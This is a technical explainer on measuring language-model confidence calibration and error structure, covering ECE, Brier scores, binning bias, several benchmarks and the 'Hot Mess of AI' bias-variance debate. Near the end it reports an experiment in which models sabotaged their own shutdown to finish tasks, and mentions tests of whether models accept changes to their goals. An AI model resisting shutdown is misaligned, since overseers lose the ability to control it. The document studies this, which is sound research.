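AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 969 pairs and the two tie in 562, so the AUROC is (969 + 281) / 1,600 = 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If B had reported 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 57.5%, its AUROC would still be 0.78, but its ECE would be 0.19.

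The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, the same split as in capability calibration. The report affects only the first term, which is 0 when $c = p$. At $p = 0.8$, the expected squared error is 0.16 if the model reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Scoring by the absolute difference instead would reward exaggeration, because the expected error would be 0.32 for a report of 80% and 0.20 for a report of 100%.

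The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under the log score. At 99.9%, the penalties are almost 1 and 6.9. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the whole log score infinite, and language models often report 100%. Evaluators therefore have to cap confidence at, say, 99%, and the choice of cap can change which model scores best.

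Weather forecasters have long split the Brier score into three parts, known as the Murphy decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The decomposition of the Brier score is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins, so a model scores better if its confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. Both models in the example have a calibration error of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.160. The whole difference between their scores comes from resolution, which is 0 for model A and 0.034 for model B.

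*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in real data when it compared three kinds of confidence for 842 answers, of which 28% were right. Stated confidence, after an adjustment to improve its calibration, had the lowest ECE (0.037 with 15 bins) but the worst Brier score (0.171), so choosing by ECE would have selected the least informative of the three. Stated confidence mostly stayed close to the overall success rate, while a measure based on consensus among answers had twice the resolution and a Brier score of 0.147.

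### Why ECE is hard to estimate

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. Suppose a model reports 49.9% confidence for half of its answers, all wrong, and 50.1% for the other half, all right. With an even number of equally wide bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two groups, and the ECE is about 0.5. With an odd number, both groups fall in the middle bin, and the ECE is 0. The effect is smaller in real cases. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's confidence ratings were 90, 95 or 100.

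Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 answers at 91% confidence, all correct, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is 0. In separate bins, each group would have a gap of 0.09. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

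Finer bins contain fewer answers, however, and random variation then pushes ECE upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence. It will rarely get exactly 40 right. The expected gap for $n$ answers with success probability $p$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

which is 0.045 here. ECE uses absolute gaps, so a bin with too many right answers doesn't offset one with too few. Ten such bins would give an expected ECE of 0.045 for a model with no calibration error at all. With all 500 answers in one bin, the figure would be 0.014.

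Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating models with known calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the models evaluators most want to identify. Even with the best method they tested, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

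### Repairs and what they cost

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. Roelofs and colleagues found that these bins consistently reduced bias in calibration estimates for image classifiers, whose confidence values cluster near 100% and leave most equal-width bins almost empty. Language models tend to state round numbers rather than the finely graded values that image classifiers produce, so equal-mass bins may arbitrarily split answers that have the same confidence. For example, suppose 300 answers all have 95% confidence and 285 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. But if the bins split the answers into three groups of 100, with 93, 95 and 97 right, the average gap is 0.013.

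Such splits may partly explain a result in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Changing from equal-width to equal-mass bins raised the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The median ECE of Jev, whose confidence values are more finely graded, hardly changed (0.157 to 0.154). The paper describes the order of the models as stable, but Sonnet 5's large lead over Jev disappeared. The wide bins may also have hidden real calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. When a model uses only a few values, a separate bin for each value avoids both the splits and the cancellation.

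Roelofs and colleagues also proposed the monotonic sweep, a method for choosing the number of equal-mass bins. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration results. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If a model's upper half of confidence values is less accurate than its lower half, the sweep falls back to a single bin and reports only the overall gap, which could be 0.

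Another repair estimates the random part of each gap and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues analysed a version that meteorologists had developed for squared calibration error:

$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\left[(s-\text{acc}_s)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_s(1-\text{acc}_s)}{n_s-1}\right]$$

where $s$ runs over the confidence values that the model uses. If 43 of 50 answers at 80% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction removes 0.0025. If 42 are right, the result is −0.0011, a negative error. Negative results have to stay in the average, because setting them to 0 would bring back some of the bias. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in direct proportion to it. In Roelofs and colleagues' tests, this estimator did better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models and worse for realistic, miscalibrated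 ones, and it varied more from sample to sample. Neither method can recover errors that cancel within a bin.

Błasiok and colleagues measure a model's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in its confidence values that would make it perfectly calibrated. In their extreme example, changing every confidence value to 50% is enough, so the distance is only 0.001, whereas ECE can be 0.5. The true distance depends on the questions, so no method that uses only confidence values and marks can determine it exactly. An estimate of 0.01 may correspond to a true distance of about 0.01 or about 0.1. For evaluators who want to keep binned ECE, Błasiok and colleagues suggest shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper limit on the distance, but with ten bins it adds 0.1, which is more than the whole ECE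 of many models.

Smoothing is easier to use. Błasiok and Nkkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced bins with weighted averages over nearby confidence values, so no boundary separates two answers with almost the same confidence. The method chooses the width of the neighbourhood automatically, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). The review also warns that several different measures have nearly the same name. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, smoothed curves were much steadier than binned ones at low confidence, where there were few answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that smooth ECE diagrams don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

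All these measures can still reward a model for making its confidence values less informative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that replacing all of a model's confidence values with their average never worsens its score on ECE or any other calibration measure known at the time. The paper proposes a measure without this flaw. It splits the answers at a confidence level, adds up confidence minus mark on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible levels. A model gets its best expected score on this measure by reporting true probabilities. Even then it scores above 0, by an amount that depends on the size and difficulty of the test, so results from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. And because the measure covers only calibration, a model that always reports its exact average accuracy as its confidence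 also scores close to 0 on a large test.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

The Brier score avoids most of these problems, but it depends strongly on accuracy. A model that always reports its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.160 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.048 if it is right 95% of the time. The second model would score much better than model B from the earlier example, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the same point about forecasting questions with different base rates, and recommends reporting at least a Brier score, a log score and a calibration measure.

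*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that if a model's confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers both stay the same, its Brier score changes linearly with accuracy. Suppose confidence averages 88% on right answers and 76% on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases. As accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.08. The model also goes from being overconfident by 23 points to being underconfident by 3, because its average confidence rises only from 83% to 87%.

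The Brier skill score makes some allowance for this by measuring the improvement over a baseline that always gives the base rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it for forecasts of real events, where the base rate is the same for every model. For confidence in answers, the base rate is the model's own accuracy:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}$$

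Model A has a skill of 0 and model B has a skill of 0.21. Skill becomes unstable for very accurate models, because their baseline is tiny (0.02 at 98% accuracy) and a few confident errors can make the skill negative. Comparing models of similar accuracy is safer, where such models exist.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private. A quarter require spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter the exact wording of well-known texts. The rest ask for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right. One volunteer did the same test once, with internet access and a minute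 per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier | ECE | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

The skill scores, which can be calculated from the first two columns, show that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the tie at the top mainly through accuracy and Opus 4.6 through better use of confidence. The human tester was less accurate than either but had the highest skill of the five. The tester's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative, because their accuracy was almost identical but their Brier scores were far apart.

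ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence. That is a strange standard. A model that is right 67% of the time and always honestly reports 67% would score 0.221 and fail it, because random guesses are wrong so predictably. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than they would have by always reporting their own accuracy.

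The ECE figures for the better models are also hard to interpret because each run has only 200 answers, divided into ten bins. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 if its answers were spread evenly over the bins, and possibly as low as 0.02 if they were concentrated in two. Much of Opus 4.6's 0.069 may therefore be bias from the small sample, but Flash-Lite's 0.344 is far too large to explain this way.

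On the unknowable questions, the leading models usually reported 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as underconfidence, which they consider safer than overconfidence. The gap may also mean that some wrong options were easy to rule out. Refusals also affect the scores, because each one counted as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on the questions about exact wording, where models often declined for copyright reasons.

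### Hard questions and easy ones

A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may be badly calibrated on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets, following a plan they had registered in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but this overall gap combines large errors in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4's results are a good example:

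| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 45% | 71% | 0.33 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 96% | 0.45 |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 54% | 50% | 0.06 |
| True-or-false trivia | 84% | 92% | 0.08 |
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 99% | 83% | 0.17 |

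On a test made up equally of logic puzzles and reading comprehension, the model's average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 5 points, because its 26-point overconfidence on one type of question would be partly offset by its 16-point underconfidence on the other. A single calibration score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

Two of these rows need some caution. The prompt for the supplied answers told models that they had written the answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this alone raises confidence. The logic result comes from 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a readable form.

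Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty is the cause. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical item, the model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can compare this estimate with the actual probability from American life tables, which removes the noise of comparing it with a score of 1 or 0.

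When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

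The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by almost one point for every point of extra difficulty, which means its confidence barely changed with the margin. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence grew by only 0.05 points per point of difficulty.

Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. A language model that checked the replies found strong evidence of this in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded every reply with any such evidence, but this left only 35 to 45 replies from each of the three models.

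### Making calibration a standard measure

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. Most benchmarks already mark each answer, and evaluators can ask for a confidence value on almost any task, so the extra work is small. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column, and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw comparable to leaving out basic training settings. Part of their argument is that developers improve what they measure, and training for helpful conversation can damage calibration even as accuracy rises.

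OpenAI documented that effect in its technical report on GPT-4, but none of the nine later releases in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review reported calibration. The two researchers call the review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. It also covers only what developers publish, so it would miss any calibration tests they run internally.

A single calibration column would be easy to get wrong. If it showed ECE, a model could reach the top by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, while the Brier score would partly repeat the accuracy column. A published response table would let readers calculate whichever score they need. Open-ended writing is still harder to score because there is often no agreed way to mark an answer right or wrong.

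Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves. That is true for a user who reads the model's stated percentage, but a developer with some labelled examples can often correct the percentages afterwards. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* did this with one number per model, fitted on pilot tasks, and several inexpensive models then matched the calibration of leading ones. This kind of adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. If a model reports 90% on both hard and easy questions, the adjusted confidence will still be the same for both.

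## Finding structure in errors

Knowing how far to trust a model's confidence doesn't help anyone repair the model. For that, they need to know what its mistakes have in common. If errors are random, studying some of them gives no clue to the next one beyond the overall error rate. Structured errors are partly predictable because they repeat, and they do so in several forms:

| Form | Example | What the response table must hold |
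|---|---|---|
| Repeated direction | Estimates of distances are nearly always too high | Numerical answers and reference values |
| Repeated wrong option | The model chooses C, which is wrong, in nine of ten runs | Answers from repeated runs |
| Concentration in a topic or subgroup | The model misses 40% of questions on contract law and 10% of the rest | Marks and a description of each item |
| Recurring type of mistake | The model forgets to convert minutes to hours | The full written responses |

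The forms of structured error often overlap. A model that fails to convert minutes to hours will give answers that are too high, mostly on questions about time.

### Repeated answers to one item

Running the same item many times separates a stable wrong answer from scatter. Suppose the correct answer is 100. In three runs, model P answers 118, 120 and 122, while model Q answers 80, 100 and 120. Statisticians split the mean squared error into two parts:

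$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the average answer minus the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. P has a bias of 20, so its mean squared error of 402.7 consists of 400 from bias (20 squared) and 2.7 from variance. Q has no bias, so its error of 266.7 is all variance. With more runs, Q's average would probably stay close to the right answer, but P's would stay near 120.

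The split also works for multiple-choice items if each answer becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the squared difference between this row and the correct one, added up over the options, which is a Brier score for several options. Here are three models that each answered a question ten times, where A is the right answer:

| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
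|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, B nine times | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A once, and B, C and D three times each | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the top two rows are equally inaccurate, but only the one that keeps choosing B has a stable wrong answer. The model in the bottom row has the highest variance share, although it is nearly always right.

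### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how capable models will fail. A model that pursued the wrong goal would make consistent errors, which count as bias. A "hot mess" would make scattered ones, which count as variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the variance share for a whole set of questions:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

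They mainly used a version of the split based on the logarithms of probabilities, and got similar results with the Brier version.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered questions from MMLU and GPQA, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also fixed reported software faults from SWE-bench, which checks the fixes with automatic tests. Each question or task normally had at least 30 responses. For MMLU and GPQA, the prompts used ten sets of worked examples, with three runs for each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as sampling noise.

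The variance share rose on every kind of task as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer ones had a higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size, and the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

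RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model that rarely fails could have a variance share near 100%, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would have a share of 0. He also pointed out that the share stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the finding about length their most robust and describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

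Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that the measure can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. Let $p_g$ be the share of runs that give the correct answer, and $p_m$ the share that give the model's most common answer. When each answer is a single letter, the variance share on one question is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

A model that is right in eight of nine runs gets the maximum of 1, and a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine runs gets 0.125.

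The effect also appears on whole benchmarks. Suppose a weak model always fails on 30 of 100 questions, succeeds 90% of the time on 20, and always succeeds on the other 50. On average it gives 32 wrong answers per run, of which 2 depart from its usual answer, so its variance share is 6%. A stronger model always fails on only 2 questions, succeeds 95% of the time on 20, and always succeeds on the other 78. On average it gives 3 wrong answers, of which 1 departs from its usual answer, so its variance share is 33%. The stronger model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its variance share is about five times as high.

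Graham and colleagues then re-measured three families of open models on the hardest fifth of MMLU. They used four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. The claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions therefore doesn't hold for these families. Hägele and colleagues note that bias and variance both fall as models grow, so variance's share of the error can rise only where bias falls proportionally faster.

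This criticism applies less to the finding about length, because the longer and shorter responses were about equally accurate. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the relationship might come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

### Patterns across items

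A confusion table compares the correct answers with the answers a model gave. In this invented example, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Correct answer | Model: implies | Model: contradicts | Model: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Contradicts | 3 | 79 | 18 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The model is right on 249 of 300 items. In 36 of its 51 errors, it answered "neither" although the sentences were related, so it gives that answer too often. In multiple-choice tests, the option letters have no fixed meaning, so it is better to count how often each wrong option is chosen within each item, over repeated runs or several models.

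Error rates by topic or subgroup are easy to misread because some will be high by chance. Suppose a model misses 20% of items and its errors fall at random. On a topic with 20 items, it would make eight or more errors about 3% of the time. If the benchmark has 40 topics of this size, the chance that at least one has eight or more errors is 73%. Someone who searched the topics and reported the worst would probably report a weakness that doesn't exist.

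The remedy is to search for patterns in one part of the items and test them on another. If the worst topic's 40% error rate was due to chance, it should fall to about 20% on new items from the same topic. A stricter threshold for statistical significance can also work when the number of groups is known, but it helps less when someone has browsed the errors and tried an unknown number of groupings.

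Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of items with high error rates, without a predefined list of topics. EDISA, a 2023 method, clusters items with similar content, similar labels and similarly large errors. Someone then has to work out what the items in each cluster have in common.

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had language models write these descriptions. They estimated the difficulty of questions in three benchmarks from the results of thousands of models, then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions and asked it to explain the difference. A second model decided which questions fitted each explanation. Cui and colleagues used separate sets of questions to propose explanations, choose the best ones and test them. Of the 15 leading explanations, 13 still separated harder from easier questions in the test set. The two that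 did not included one about converting units of time, which had sounded just as plausible as the others.

The largest effect came from faults in the benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the questions that the second model matched to "flawed reference answer" were harder by about 3.7 on a log-odds scale. A model with an even chance on a typical question would get one of these marked right only about 2% of the time. These were only 1% of the test questions, but they show that a search for model weaknesses will also find mistakes in the answer key. Held-out items don't guard against this if their keys contain the same kind of mistake. Cui and colleagues pooled thousands of models, so their explanations describe what is hard for models in general. A team looking for one model's weaknesses would have to use that model's own results.

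### Four models and 300 writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, looked for structure in errors that several models share. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing and notation systems, such as whether it runs from right to left or uses diacritics. The models were right on 74.5% to 81.5% of the 3,000 items. On 172 items, all four disagreed with the answer key.

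Fukui first sorted these unanimous errors by direction. In 137 cases the models said yes and the key said no, which he calls over-attribution, and in 35 it was the other way round. He then sorted them by feature. The question of whether a script is used for religion accounted for 75, all of them over-attributions. To measure this concentration, he divided the feature's share of the unanimous errors by its share of the items that had a usable answer:

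$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{75/172}{0.106} = 4.1$$

An enrichment of 1 would mean that the feature had only its proportional share of the unanimous errors. However, models that often disagree with the key on a feature will also do so unanimously more often, even if their errors are independent. On religion, the four models were only 45% to 61% accurate. Multiplying their error rates gives an expected 16 unanimous errors on religion and about 4 on the other nine features combined. The actual total was 172, so the errors overlap heavily. But independent errors would have put about 80% of the unanimous errors in religion, more than the 44% that Fukui found. The enrichment of 4.1 therefore mostly reflects how often the models and the key disagreed about religion.

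The direction of the errors also needs a baseline. Excluding religion leaves 62 over-attributions and 35 under-attributions, and Fukui tested this split against an even one. That comparison is right only if the key has as many yes answers as no answers. If two-thirds of its answers were no, errors that were equally likely on both kinds of item would produce two over-attributions for every under-attribution. The key probably contains more no answers, because several of the features are rare, such as having been invented independently.

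A more serious problem is that the key may be wrong. Fukui built it with Claude's help for an earlier paper, *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026). According to the key, Arabic and hiragana don't use diacritics, although Arabic has marks for short vowels and hiragana has small strokes that turn "ka" into "ga". The key also lists demotic Egyptian as not written from right to left, although it was, and Phoenician as having no pictographic origin. Yet that paper mentions that the letter A, which comes from the Phoenician alphabet, began as the head of an ox. In all four cases, every model gave the more defensible answer. These cases come from 29 examples that Fukui picked out, so they don't show what share of the 172 is doubtful.

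For religion, the question and the answer key don't match. The models had to say whether a script is used for religion, but Fukui defends the key's answers by arguing that scripts such as Manchu and Mongolian are not primarily religious. He acknowledges that both were widely used to copy Buddhist texts, so a well-informed person could also have answered yes.

Fukui concludes that the models share stereotypes about non-Western scripts because they learned from the same web text, and notes that their error patterns remain strongly correlated without the religion question. But a mistake in the answer key makes all four models appear wrong together, and 63% of the remaining unanimous errors concern pictographic origin, diacritics or direction, the same topics as the doubtful answers above. Problems in the reference data could therefore have produced much of the pattern. To find out, specialists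 would need to answer the same questions as the models, for the 172 items and a random sample of the others, without seeing the key or the models' answers.

### Building and coding error categories

To find recurring types of mistake, a team usually starts by reading a sample of wrong answers and noting what went wrong in each. It groups the notes into categories, writes a definition and examples for each, and decides how to treat a response with several mistakes. Two people then label the mistakes in a new sample without seeing each other's labels. Where they disagree, the team revises the definitions and tests them on another sample. The two labelers should also read some right answers without being told which answers are right. If a supposed mistake is just as common in the right answers, it doesn't explain the wrong ones.

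Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, can be low even when they agree on most items, if nearly all the items fall into one category. To check his database, Fukui had two people independently code 40 of the 300 writing systems. Their overall kappa was 0.88, and the kappa between people and the original coding was 0.93. For the presence of curved strokes, however, kappa was −0.04 although raw agreement was 92.9%. Two coders would get these figures if they judged 28 scripts and each found only one without curved strokes, but not the same one. They would agree on 26 of the 28, but chance alone would produce about the same agreement. Such a result doesn't show whether the coders can recognise the rare category, so the team needs to add more examples of it.

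High agreement also doesn't prove the coding is correct. Coders who follow the same bad rule will still agree, as the religion question shows.

Language models can code far more responses than people can, but they need the same checks. Graham and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 20 answers to the same question into groups, separating answers that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They tested it in several ways:

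- They repeated the sorting three times with the answers in a different order. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90 (1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance).
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the same work and scored 0.85 against the original groupings.
- They made 87 sets of answers with known groups, some with a single deviant answer among 20, and Opus sorted them all correctly.
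- They compared the groups with clusters of embeddings. When Opus split a set, the clustering also split it 95% of the time.

The clustering test is weak because clustering produced 6.3 groups per set on average, compared with 1.5 for Opus, and would have split most sets anyway. The made-up sets are stronger evidence, but their groups were probably clearer than those in real answers. Both judges come from the same company and may miss the same things. None of the tests compared the model's groups with people's groups on real answers, and a benchmark that relies on a model coder should make that comparison.

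Models can also propose the categories, as in Cui and colleagues' study. Models tend to propose the same idea several times in different words, which could make one common mistake look like several less common ones. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues grouped descriptions with similar embeddings and had a model merge those that meant the same thing.

### From category to cause

An error category describes the response, not its cause. In the earlier problem, Maya buys three €12 tickets with a €50 note. If a model writes that 3 × 12 is 34 and answers €16, a coder will call this a calculation error. The model may be bad at multiplication, but it may also have worked out the right product and written the wrong digit, or been influenced by the numbers in a similar problem from its training data. Asking it for 3 × 12 separately, or giving it a calculator, would help to distinguish these causes.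 If it always multiplies correctly when asked separately, more practice in arithmetic is unlikely to help.

A label can also suggest a motive that isn't there. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to work through a series of problems and allow someone to shut them down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers later ran a test with a prompt that made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, most of this resistance disappeared.

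As an explanation, "incoherence" has the same weakness. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that a model can make scattered errors because it loses track of earlier information, never looks for information it needs, or weighs the information badly. The post proposes repeating the key facts just before the decision, then giving the model a way to ask for more, and seeing which failures disappear. It predicts that these two steps would fix most of the failures, but reports no results. The test should also include an irrelevant reminder of the same length for comparison, because any interruption might change the model's answer.

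Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove a feature that seemed to make them hard, changing as little else as possible, and the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the feature makes questions harder, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside the model on questions that have it.

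## How many questions, models and repeats are needed

With 1,000 questions, an evaluator can measure the accuracy of a 95% accurate model to within about 1.4 percentage points, but may have far too few questions to study its errors. If two such models err independently, they will both miss only about 2.5 questions (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000), too few to show which wrong answers they tend to choose. Real models share more errors. Two such models with an error consistency of 0.47 would both miss about 25 questions, but an error agreement estimated from 25 questions still has a standard error of about 0.10.

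Other measures also use only part of the data. On a 500-item benchmark, the worst-tenth loss is calculated from 50 items, and a model that uses ten confidence levels equally often gives 50 answers at each. Tieman and Markou compared two models only if there were at least 30 questions that one of them got wrong. On AIME, which had 90 questions, 562 of their 703 pairs met this requirement. When they measured how often all five members of a panel gave the same wrong answer, they left out GSM8K because too few panels had enough questions that all five members got wrong.

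### Dividing up 250,000 responses

A benchmark with 500 items, 10 wordings, 5 repeats and 10 models needs 250,000 responses. Cutting any one of these factors to a fifth reduces the total to 50,000, but the losses are different:

| Cut | What is lost |
|---|---|
| 500 items to 100 | Intervals become about 2.2 times as wide, and the worst tenth is only 10 items |
| 10 wordings to 2 | With one changed wording, its effect could be peculiar to that wording |
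| 5 repeats to 1 | Nothing separates an effect of wording from random variation between runs |
| 10 models to 2 | One pair remains instead of 45, with no other models from which to estimate a chance baseline |

Repeats can't replace items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's average score into a part from the choice of items and a part from the randomness of the answers. With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each,

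$$\text{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{item}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)$$

More runs per item reduce only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so $V_{\text{item}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{run}}$ is 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For 500 items, the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points with one run to 1.5 with five. Collecting the same 2,500 responses from 2,500 different items would reduce it to 1.0.

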